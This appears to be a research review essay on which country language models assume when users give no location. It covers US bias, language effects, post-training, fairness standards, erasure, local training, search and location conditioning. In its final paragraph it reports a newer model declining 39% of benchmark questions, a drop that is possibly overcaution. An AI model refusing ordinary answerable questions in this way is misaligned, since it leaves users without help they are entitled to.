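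## Which country do models assume when the user does not say?

Someone who asks a chatbot for "the emergency number" may need 911, 112, 999 or something else, depending on the country. Recent models seem to choose a country mainly by the language of the question, favouring American rules for questions in English and Chinese rules for questions in Chinese. They also often include American answers when the question is in another language, and post-training appears to make this more common.

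Asking a question without naming a country tests a model's default assumption separately from its knowledge. A wrong answer about Spain's emergency number would show a gap in knowledge. When the user names no country, even a model that can give every country's number has to choose which ones to include, and that choice shows its default.

### American answers to questions in other languages

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build LocQA, a test from Google Research. Its 44 questions ask about things like the drinking age, the national currency and the start of the fiscal year, without naming a country. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and found the correct answers for 49 locales, each a pairing of a language with a country, such as Spanish in Peru or French in Switzerland. This produced 2,156 question-answer pairs (44 ×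 49). The researchers put the questions to 32 models with no other instructions.

Their US bias score covers the 11 languages other than English:

US bias = observed frequency of the US answer − expected frequency of the US answer

The observed frequency is the share of responses that include the US answer. The expected frequency accounts for countries whose own answer happens to match the US one. For example, if two countries share a language and one of them also has the US drinking age of 21, the expected frequency for that question is 0.5, so a response of "21" contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

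On average, 50% of responses included the US answer, compared with an expected 26%, which gives a score of 0.24. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. The scores may differ partly because some models gave a definite answer more often than others. About 18% of responses contained neither a correct local answer nor the US one, and models with more such responses tended to have lower scores.

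| How the US answer appeared | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted alongside a correct local answer | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for an international phone code, a model lists those of Korea, the US and Japan |
| Preferred to other valid local answers | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model gives 911, which is right in Mexico but not in Spain |
| Replacing the local answer | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gives the date of the American one |

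Another 1.4% of responses explicitly compared the local answer with the American one. Most of the remaining US answers were coincidences.

Replacing the local answer is the most serious of the three failures in the table and the least common. Insertion, the most common, often isn't clearly a mistake. The person asking in Korean could be anywhere, and the response covers Japan as well as the US. The researchers checked responses only for local answers and the US answer, so their study can't show whether models insert American answers more often than British or Chinese ones.

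The score also penalises long lists. A response that correctly gave the emergency number of every Spanish-speaking country would include 911, because Mexico uses it. The observed frequency would be 1, but the expected frequency would be lower because Spain uses 112. The response would therefore add to the US bias score without favouring the US.

Models still gave some American answers when the researchers added a line such as "Locale: Mexico" to the prompt. The US share of a model's errors tended to be higher in more accurate models (correlation 0.49). A more accurate model can still give fewer wrong American answers overall, because it makes fewer errors. For example, if a model errs 30% of the time and a tenth of its errors are American, 3% of its answers are wrong American ones. If a better model errs 10% of the time and a fifth of its errors are American, the figure is 2%.

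### Countries that share a language

LocQA also measures which countries models favour within a language. Its score, like a representation ratio, is a country's share of the matching answers in models' responses divided by the country's expected share. The US, Spain, Mexico and Argentina scored above 1 in Spanish, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador scored below 1. In French, France was overrepresented and Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo were underrepresented.

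Countries with ten times as many speakers of the language tended to score about 0.19 higher. The number of speakers explained 41% of the variation in scores. It does not fully account for the score of the Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, which has tens of millions of French speakers.

In English, the US was overrepresented, and Australia, New Zealand and South Africa were underrepresented. But LocQA's seven English-speaking countries don't include India, Nigeria, Pakistan or the Philippines, because the researchers looked for countries with at least a million native speakers. LocQA therefore can't show how models treat most English speakers outside the US.

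### What post-training adds

Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared open models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. They showed both versions three sample questions that have the same answer in every country, such as 2 + 2, so the untuned models would answer in the right format. In every model family, the tuned version had a higher US bias score.

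The two versions have different scores even though they learned from the same pretraining corpus, so the corpus can't be the whole cause of the bias.

It is less clear what post-training changed. The tuned models gave more answers per question, and the increase in answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in US bias. The models may therefore have learned to list more options rather than to assume that their users are American. Pretraining could still matter in that case, because the countries a model adds to a list may be the ones that appear most often in its pretraining data.

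Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found that post-training had a large effect on a related behaviour, which country a model sides with in a dispute. They described disputes between two countries to seven models, before and after post-training, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training and favoured it with odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. Post-training moved all three Western-made models against China and three of the four Chinese-made ones towards it.

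The paper's conclusion that such bias originates in post-training is too strong. It describes six of the seven untuned models as near neutral, but their scores range down to odds of about 2 to 1 against China. It also acknowledges that untuned models may have preferences that a forced choice doesn't reveal. And a model that takes China's side in a dispute won't necessarily assume that its user lives there.

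The effect of post-training also varies by model. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that post-training made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more willing to put a person's preferences above cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral follow the norms more. The rise in US bias could therefore depend on what developers put in their post-training data.

### What the OLMo models could show

The OLMo models are well suited to finding the cause because the Allen Institute for AI has released both the models and their training data. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 saved after each stage of training. The stages after pretraining are supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

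In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) used these versions to trace another kind of default. They asked Olmo 3 7B to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, 30 times each. The share of questions with one dominant answer rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 35.8%, 46.2% and 51.5% after the three later training stages.

The researchers then asked each question in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The share of questions where the same answer stayed dominant across these rewordings rose only slightly, from 9.8% after pretraining to 12.6% at the end of training. Nearly all of the growth in dominant answers was in ones that changed with the wording.

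The country a model assumes might follow the same pattern. If a model answers 911 however the user asks for the emergency number, that default probably comes from pretraining, but if it answers 911 for only one wording, post-training is a more likely cause.

Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, may be the best place to start. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), on questions OLMo 2 could otherwise get right, misleading cues changed its answer in 5.3% of cases before supervised fine-tuning and 57.7% after it, the largest change between any two stages.

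Researchers could also count how often "emergency number" appears near 911, 999 and 112 in the pretraining corpus, then check whether the untuned model's answers match those proportions. If the answers change after fine-tuning, a search of the fine-tuning examples might explain why. Vo and colleagues found, for instance, that Olmo's most common answer when asked for a random number changed from 1 to 42 during fine-tuning, and that the fine-tuning data included a request for a random number with the answer 42. But they could trace only a small fraction of defaults to a single example.

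LocQA tests both the untuned and tuned versions of two Olmo 3 models, but its US bias score suits them poorly because it leaves out questions in English, and Olmo 3's web text consists of pages that contain English. A better test would use the English questions and compare the US with other English-speaking countries.

Some evidence suggests that models' defaults don't always match the most common usage in web text. Miao and colleagues asked models about temperatures, distances and prices without indicating the user's country. The models mostly answered in metric units, although about 70% of speed units in the web text the researchers searched were imperial and room-size units were evenly split. The results for prices fit better with the idea that models default to what appears most often in their training data. Gemini always answered in dollars, and "USD" appeared in the searched text about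 twice as often as all the other tested currencies combined.

### The default follows the language of the question

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) recorded which country each response assumed, whereas LocQA tests for American answers. They wrote 60 short prompts about law and public services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese. Seven models, four American and three Chinese, answered each prompt under three sets of developer instructions. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 responses.

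The table pools results from the seven models. The middle set of instructions, which asked the model to be helpful and concise, gave results broadly similar to those with no instructions.

| Instructions and language | US | China | Another single country | Several countries, or none in particular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions, English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 71.7% |
| No instructions, Chinese | 0.9% | 51.0% | 0.3% | 47.9% |
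| "Give only one answer", English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| "Give only one answer", Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 0.9% | 43.3% |

In all seven models, the country assumed followed the language of the prompt, wherever the developer was based. When told to give one answer in English, the Chinese models chose the US more often than the American models did (81.1% compared with 69.6%). The American models Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each gave 180 responses to Chinese-language prompts and never assumed the US.

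These models therefore don't have a single default country. English-language web text about taxes or labour law may be largely about American institutions, and Chinese text about Chinese ones. Wang and Suresh suggest this difference as one possible cause, but their study can't separate its effect from the effects of post-training or of hidden instructions that companies add to their products.

Differences in method may explain why this audit, unlike LocQA, found a lack of American answers in Chinese. LocQA counts any response that includes the US answer, while this audit recorded each response's main country. A Chinese response that explained China's rules and briefly mentioned American ones would count as US bias only in LocQA. The two studies also used different questions and models.

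In English, the results depend heavily on the instruction to give one answer. Without it, more than two-thirds of the responses compared several countries or stayed general. An app that requires short answers could therefore make the same model usually apply American law. Readers can't tell from the language of a response whether it assumes the US, because models write American English by default, as Nayeem and Rafiei found, even when the content applies everywhere.

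The audit covers only two languages, each with one dominant country, so it can't show whether a question in Spanish would lead models to assume Spain or Mexico. Its prompts are also bare phrases, and real users often give more context. Still, many people write in a language whose dominant country is not their own. A Chinese speaker in Vancouver who needs Canadian tax rules could get China's rules when writing in Chinese and American rules when writing in English.

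### How often it happens with real questions

*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) looked for American framing in answers to 3,077 real English questions that people had asked chatbots. An answer failed if the question gave no sign of a country and the answer presented American laws, institutions or dollar amounts as if they applied everywhere. It passed if it clearly said the information was American or told the user to check local rules. In one failure, a user asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, and the model listed American agencies.

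| Model | Failures without web search | Failures with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 21% |

The average failure rate was about 9% without search and 13% with it. Search significantly reduced failures only for Gemini. The paper reports no significant effect for the other two models, but it used a test that could detect only reductions, and Claude's failure rate doubled. Search results may be mostly American when the question is in English.

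These rates are much lower than LocQA's, partly because many real questions, such as those about protein-rich foods, have the same answer everywhere, so models almost always pass them. If only a third of the questions depended on the country (a hypothetical figure), an overall failure rate of 9% would mean a 27% failure rate on those questions.

The measurement is also rough. Two annotators applying the rule to the same answers agreed only weakly, with a kappa score of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they discussed their differences, the score rose to 0.40. GPT-5.4 mini graded the full set and was 83% accurate on 31 hand-labelled examples of this rule. With that many errors, its estimate could be far from the true rate when that rate is around 9%. The ranking of the models is uncertain for the same reason, though Claude's rise with search is large enough that it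 is probably real.

### Clues about the user

Users often reveal where they live during a longer conversation, but Miao and colleagues found that models often still default to the wrong units even when they can work out the user's country. Stating "I am from France" outright narrowed the gap between identifying the country and using its units for every model family except Llama.

When the prompt gave no clues about the user's country, most of the models' guesses were "unknown". When they named a country, it was most often the US. The larger of two Qwen models named the US 94% of the time, while the smaller one gave no guess. Yet the models tended to use metric units, so a model's guess about where the user lives can differ from the conventions it follows in its answers.

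A user's name can also be a clue, and chatbots often have access to it because users sign their emails and some products remember personal details. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave four open models 900 first names from 30 countries and asked for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. Another model then judged whether each response favoured a particular culture.

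Korean and Russian names had some of the strongest effects. With Llama, they raised the share of responses favouring the matching culture by 40 to 50 percentage points. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had little effect or reduced the share slightly. Without a name, the models favoured Japanese and Indian culture most, not American. This may be partly because a judge can more easily recognise a kimono as Japanese than jeans as American.

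Names that several countries share show which country a model favours:

| Name | Share of responses that favoured each country |
|---|---|
| Mark | US 10.1%, UK 5.6%, Ireland 3.0%, Canada 1.0% |
| Juan | Mexico 13.9%, US 11.3%, Spain 6.2%, Peru 3.0% |
| Maria | Mexico 11.5%, US 9.1%, Italy 9.0%, Spain 4.7%, Brazil 3.0%, Portugal 0.8% |

Pawar and colleagues describe this as flattening, because the models link a shared name mostly to one dominant country. Population explains part of the pattern. The US has between eight and nine times as many people as Canada, so a tenfold gap for Mark is not far from the population ratio. But Brazil has about 1.6 times as many people as Mexico and only a quarter of Mexico's share for Maria.

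A name is weak evidence of a user's country. A Juan in Chicago may never have lived in Mexico, and someone asking for dinner ideas may not want food from their ancestors' country. The models in this study are also at least a year and a half old, and each request was a single question with no other context.

### When is a guess reasonable?

If a model has to assume one country, the country with the most users is the most likely to be right, but it can still be wrong for most users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 35% of the people who ask a question in English live in the US and no other country has more than 15%. The US is then the best single guess, but it is wrong for 65% of users.

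Assuming the country with the most users also doesn't always give the answer that suits the most users. Nearly everyone outside the US uses Celsius, so with these numbers a weather forecast in Celsius would suit most users, even though more of them live in the US than in any other country. The models in Miao and colleagues' study likewise used metric units. Questions about income tax have no such majority answer, because every country has its own rules.

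Whether to ask depends on how often the guess is wrong and how much a wrong answer matters:

ask if (1 − p) × W > A

Here p is the share of users for whom the default answer is right, W is the harm from a wrong answer, and A is the inconvenience of having to answer a question first. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as an extra question, asking is better unless the default is right for at least 90% of users. No English-speaking country is likely to have 90% of a global chatbot's users. Wrong units in a recipe are easy to notice and convert, so W is small and a guess is usually fine.

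Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask for the location when a question depends on local rules, or state at the start which country the answer covers. They also warn that too many questions could burden newcomers and international students, who may not know the local terms. Stating the country takes a few words, but it works only if the user notices it and realises that the rules differ elsewhere.

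When a user needs an emergency number, asking which country they are in could be the worst option, because they may not have time to reply. A short list, with 911 for the US and Canada, 112 for the European Union and 999 for the UK, would help many people immediately. That list would count as US bias under LocQA if the question were in French or German.

A user's location does not always show which country a question is about. An American living in Lima who asks when taxes are due may mean Peruvian taxes, American taxes or both, and only the user can say which.

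## What would fair representation be, and what could bring models closer to it?

A country can have far too much training text by one reasonable standard of fairness and too little by another. Developers don't have to choose a standard before taking useful steps, such as training on more languages, searching local sources and giving the model the user's location. All of these steps have drawbacks, and the evidence that they help is mixed.

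### Four standards of fairness

The table shows roughly what share of training text the United States and India would get under four standards.

| Standard | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all 193 UN members | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Population | 4% | 18% |
| Potential users (here, English speakers) | 20% | 9–18% |
| Visibility (here, GDP as a stand-in) | 26% | 3.5% |

India's share of English speakers is given as a range because estimates of how many Indians speak English run from about 130 million, based on the census, to about 270 million. GDP is only a rough proxy for visibility, but there seem to be no published totals of page views for each country's people, places and institutions.

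The fair American share varies by a factor of about 50, depending on how fairness is defined. In four of the image collections discussed earlier, the American share of captions was roughly 14% to 21%, which is at least 26 times an equal share but close to or below the country's share of English speakers.

The best argument for giving every country an equal share of the text is that people everywhere need some of the same things from a chatbot. Someone in Tuvalu who asks about local schools or courts needs about as much information as someone in India. But strictly equal shares would give Tuvalu more than 100,000 times as much text per inhabitant as India, and nobody has written that much about Tuvalu. A minimum amount of text for every country would keep most of the benefit.

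Representing countries in proportion to their populations treats every person as equally important, but people also want to know about things far from home. Norway has less than 0.1% of the world's population, so this standard would leave little room for Henrik Ibsen or Edvard Munch, whose work people study all over the world.

A developer might prefer to cover the places its users come from, since those users ask the questions. This would help some regions outside the US. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) puts the region's share of global traffic to AI platforms at 14%, while it has about 8% of the world's population. But this standard is circular. People who get poor answers about their own country have less reason to use a chatbot, and their low usage would then justify the poor answers.

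A corpus that matched visibility would cover the things people look up, and a model trained on it might better judge which names its users know. But it would also copy existing inequalities of fame. American studios have made their actors famous in Kenya, while few Americans have seen a Kenyan film, and a corpus that reproduced this imbalance would count as fair. Chatbots could then widen the gap by recommending people who are already famous. Visibility is also a poor guide to need, because a district hospital in Hanoi matters a great deal to its patients even if almost nobody else looks it up.

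Visibility is still the best of the four for finding out whether web text adds its own distortion to the world's unequal fame. As a goal for developers, it seems weaker than providing a minimum amount of reliable text for every country and allocating the rest by demand.

### When is absence a harm?

Almost everything a chatbot writes leaves out almost every person and place, and most of these absences harm nobody. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) lists six things researchers need to specify before they call an absence erasure. The table applies them to an invented case in which a user asks for the great novelists of the twentieth century and the chatbot names only Europeans and Americans.

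| Component | In this example |
|---|---|
| Target (who or what is missing) | African novelists |
| Object of analysis (where they are missing) | The chatbot's list |
| Base knowledge (what the output should reflect) | World literature in any language |
| Background conditions (a pattern that it would be wrong to continue) | Western critics' long neglect of African writing |
| Alternative (a better output) | A list that includes Chinua Achebe |
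| De-emphasis (how the two outputs differ) | Omission |

By this definition, the list erases African novelists because an alternative list would give them more prominence and do less to continue the neglect. Leaving a Moldovan village mayor off a list of world leaders is not erasure, because adding the mayor would not improve the list.

Liu and colleagues point out that users of a general-purpose chatbot may expect it to know about other cultures from sources in other languages, even if its developer trained it only on English. The developer then couldn't use a gap in the training data as an excuse for a poor answer, even if the gap caused it.

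An omission can also harm people other than those it leaves out. For example, a text that plays down colonial history by not mentioning the colonial states harms Indigenous communities rather than the states.

The earlier study compared how often models completed "I live in" with a country's name to that country's share of English speakers. Liu and colleagues see no clear reason why the two numbers should match, and suggest that each country's share of the model's users might be an equally good baseline. They are also unsure whether the study measured the erasure of Pakistan or of Pakistan's English speakers. In the nine papers on erasure that they reviewed, researchers rarely described what a better output would look like.

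A representation ratio below 1 is therefore not a harm in itself, and harm is possible even at a ratio of 1, because the neglect may already have made African novelists less famous than they would otherwise be. Under this definition, people who disagree about which historical patterns are unjust will also disagree about the list.

### Private people may prefer to stay unknown

Having little text in the training data can be an advantage for someone who isn't a public figure. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, tested whether eight models associated people with particular facts. They used sentences such as "X lives in Y" and measured how strongly each model favored the true answer over false ones. The associations were reliably stronger for famous people than for invented ones, who had no online data.

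They then tested GPT-4o on ordinary residents of the European Union, in studies with 303 participants. It got 11 of 50 personal attributes, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken, right at least 60% of the time. Seventy-two percent of participants wanted control over what models associate with their names.

Many of these attributes are easy to guess from a name. Someone called Giulia Rossi is probably a woman who speaks Italian. Staufer and Morehouse note that GPT-4o also did well on traits that are less common worldwide, such as blue eyes. But blue eyes are common in northern Europe, so a Finnish name could be enough for a good guess. Obscurity gives less protection than it seems to, because a model can infer things about people it has never read about. It does still protect details that nobody could guess, such as an address or a medical history.

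This is a good reason to aim any extra coverage at public figures, places and institutions. But the boundary between public and private isn't always clear, since a village doctor is a private person who also provides a public service.

### Training on more languages

The most direct remedy is to train on more text from outside the English-speaking world. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes Apertus, a pair of open models developed in Switzerland and trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. The table compares the percentage of correct answers on tests of regional knowledge for Apertus and OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English text.

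| Test | Apertus 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE V1 (44 languages) | 54.8 | 33.8 | 57.0 | 50.6 |
| INCLUDE V2 (45 languages) | 37.3 | 30.6 | 38.5 | 37.5 |
| SwitzerlandQA (5 languages) | 62.1 | 52.5 | 60.2 | 62.4 |
| BLEnD (everyday customs) | 72.2 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 79.4 |
| CulturalBench (questions in English) | 55.2 | 69.5 | 58.1 | 74.8 |

The smaller Apertus model did far better than its OLMo counterpart on INCLUDE, which draws on regional exams in local languages. But the OLMo model scored much higher on CulturalBench, which consists of English questions about cultures around the world. Apertus may have gained more ability to read other languages than knowledge of other countries.

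The models differ in size, training data and design, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The larger Apertus model scored lower than OLMo 2 32B on MMLU, a general knowledge test in English (65.2% compared with 71.9%), despite having more than twice as many parameters. One reason may be that its developers devoted more of the training to other languages. Another may be that they respected website owners' requests to keep AI crawlers out, which removed about 8% of their English text and 4% of their text in other languages.

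In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from local training in a small test. They compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models on questions about French culture, asked in French. CroissantLLM, trained with a focus on French, answered 11 of the 84 questions correctly (13.1%), while the general multilingual Qwen3 answered 3 (3.6%).

### Why local text may not help people who ask in English

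Adding Vietnamese pages about a Hanoi hospital to a model's training data may not fully help users who ask about the hospital in English. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models which country various people, cities and landmarks belonged to, using about 800 questions in each of 13 languages. Several models correctly placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English.

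All 14 models made fewer errors when the question was in the main language of the country it was about. Llama 3 70B was wrong 2.4% of the time in that language and 9.9% of the time in other languages. For the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, the error rates were 10.0% and 45.8%.

These figures probably exaggerate how much knowledge is tied to one language. When the question is in Arabic and the right answer is Saudi Arabia, a model can be right just by guessing an Arabic-speaking country, even if it has no information about the artist. The higher error rates also average over all the other languages, including cases such as Swahili questions about Nepal, but models generally did well in English.

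Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, used a better method. They asked about 80 models general questions and questions about local culture, both in English and in one of 13 local languages. A statistical model placed all the questions on one scale of difficulty and estimated each model's ability in each condition. They then calculated:

knowledge gap = (local-language ability − English ability) on local questions − (local-language ability − English ability) on general questions

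The second difference measures how much worse a model handles the language itself, so subtracting it from the first shows whether the local language gives better access to local knowledge. In Telugu and Nepali, the average differences were −0.27 on local questions and −1.22 on general ones, so the knowledge gap was 0.95.

If a model gets local and general questions right half the time in English, it would get about 43% of the local questions right in Telugu or Nepali, but only 23% of the general ones. English's lead is therefore much smaller for local knowledge. The knowledge gap was positive for 98% of the combinations of model and language.

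Part of this gap could come from translation, because the name of a local custom may be harder to recognise in English. Native speakers checked the translations, which makes translation less likely to explain the whole gap. But when Li and Shi tested models on 240 entities, asking in Chinese hardly changed how many the models recognised. Local text probably helps people who ask in English, but less than it helps people who ask in the local language.

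### Giving some sources more weight

Developers could also train a model more often on the non-US text they already have. Apertus doesn't test this, because Hernández-Cano and colleagues kept most languages in roughly their natural proportions. The best evidence is an experiment by Chan and colleagues, in which evening out how often countries were mentioned weakened small models' tendency to pick the more-mentioned country as larger. There seems to be no comparable test of whether repeating non-US text improves a model's knowledge of people and institutions.

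If a corpus has only ten pages about a hospital, training a model on each page ten times adds no facts that aren't on those pages. Fine-tuning a model to name neglected countries more often doesn't add facts about those countries either.

Repeated pages are also easier for a model to memorise word for word, which is a risk if they contain private details. Apertus's developers reduced this risk by not training the model to predict about 2% of the tokens. They report that this suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages that appeared 128 times. They also replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders.

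### Searching local sources

Search can supply facts that a model never learned, and it works very well when the right text is easy to find. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on Latin American culture. Giving it facts from a database cut its errors by 74%, and giving it passages of text worked slightly better. But both the questions and the database came from Spanish Wikipedia, so the answers were nearly always available. That source is also uneven, with 1,306 articles on music and 140 on crafts.

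Searching the open web helped much less in *MSQA*. Chen and colleagues had native speakers write 1,064 questions in 11 languages, using local sources. With web search, GPT-5.2 and a model from ByteDance gained only four to five percentage points, and DeepSeek V3.2 gained nothing. In another comparison, translating the questions into English raised the score from 21.1% to 25.5%, about as much as search did, and doing both was no better than doing one.

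One reason is that the facts were hard to find in English. A check of the 913 questions in other languages found direct English evidence for only 43. *CORAL* (2026) makes the general point that rewriting or translating a query can't help if the collection lacks local evidence or if sources from elsewhere crowd it out.

A developer can therefore do more by giving a model local collections to search. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026) proposes a collection of Indonesian journal articles. Its system extracts facts from the articles. When a user asks a question, a model writes a hypothetical passage that would answer it, and the system looks for facts that resemble the passage.

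Without such measures, chatbots may use fewer local sources than search engines do. Kerche and colleagues wrote questions about 1,901 news events in nine Latin American countries and sent them to three search engines and four language models with web search. When the user was in the country and asked in its language, 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. The share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for the models.

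The domestic share was generally higher in countries with more registered websites, so search has some of the same inequality as the training data. The models were older and mostly small, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and current ones may select sources differently. A higher domestic share isn't always better. Kerche and colleagues recommend a mix of domestic and foreign outlets, since foreign outlets can add perspectives that the local press lacks.

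### Telling the model where the user is

Models often have local knowledge that they don't use until someone mentions the country. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that had one American and one local answer. It compared English questions that began with "I live in [country]" with questions in that country's language without that statement.

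Stating the country usually raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The average gain was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the 27B version. Some of the gain may come from asking in English, which models handle better. But adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or currency, also produced much of the same gain.

In a separate test, the same statement made models' stories more stereotyped and more alike. The increase in similarity was clear for the Gemma models, but for GPT-4o it was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also tried adjusting the model's internal state to favour local answers. This avoided much of the added stereotyping and similarity, but it requires access to the model's internals.

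In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested whether naming a country changes the values that models express. They gave eight models a questionnaire that researchers use to compare national cultures, including attitudes to authority and free time. By default, five of the models gave answers closest to those of the United States. When the instructions named one of six countries, seven models' answers moved closer overall to those of the named countries, while Llama 3.1's answers moved further away in five of the six cases.

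The method failed for France. Combined across the models, the distance from French survey answers grew by 14%, and every model told to answer as French ended up closer to US answers than to French ones. But a model that imitates French attitudes badly could still give a French user the right tax rules, so the study is only weak evidence about which country models default to or what they assume their users know.

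A stated country can also appear in answers where it doesn't belong. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) tested five models by giving them the user's country along with 100 requests unrelated to location. Asked for a metaphor about time, one model wrote that time is a tide in Kiribati. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers with such geographic references rose from 0.04% to as much as 31.7%. Even listing the location as "Unknown" raised the share to as much as 2.9%.

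Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the user's location in 16.0% of answers when it was in a profile placed before the user's message, but in 3.8% when it was in the developer's instructions. Mentioning Kiribati unnecessarily is also much less serious than giving the wrong emergency number. It therefore seems worthwhile for developers to state the user's country in products whose users ask about laws, prices or services. If the developer doesn't know the country, the model can ask the user.

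### Does scale help?

Larger models learn more from the same text, but they may still not catch up on neglected countries. In an early study, *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that larger models improved everywhere but not evenly. The researchers gave models the names of 39,504 places, recorded the models' internal states, and trained a simple program to predict each place's latitude and longitude from those states.

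In the Pythia family, larger models made smaller errors in locating places on every continent. But the Gini coefficient of the errors rose with model size, meaning the errors became more unequal between countries. The models located places more accurately in countries that the training data mentioned more often, though this relationship was weak. A place's population made no difference, so the improvement did not favour the places where most people live.

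The rise in inequality is less alarming than it sounds, because the Gini coefficient measures relative differences. Suppose a larger model cuts the error for one country from 10 to 1 and for another from 20 to 4. The difference between them falls from 10 to 3, but the Gini coefficient rises because the second country's error is now four times the first's instead of twice.

Newer evidence is mixed. *ListQA* (2026), which tests whether models can recall lists of facts from Wikipedia, found that models of every family and size did worst on Africa and Asia. It attributes this to a shortage of training text, but South America was among the best-performing continents despite its very small share of English image captions. The test is also poorly suited to comparing continents, since 78% of its questions are about North America.

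*MSQA* scores models by combining the share of all questions they get right with the share they get right among those they try to answer. From OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the score rose from 51.0 to 58.8 in English and from an average of 45.3 to 55.7 in the other ten languages. English's lead therefore fell from 5.7 points to 3.1. The largest gain was in Japanese, from 30.1 to 48.0.

This suggests that newer models can perform more evenly across languages as they improve, at least for these 11, which don't include Hindi, Arabic or Swahili. It doesn't show that size is the cause, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data. A newer model can also score lower. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the score fell from 43.9 to 11.3 in Chinese and from 51.0 to 16.9 in Thai. Opus 4.7 declined to answer 39% of all questions, up from 18%, so the drop may reflect greater caution more than lost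 knowledge.
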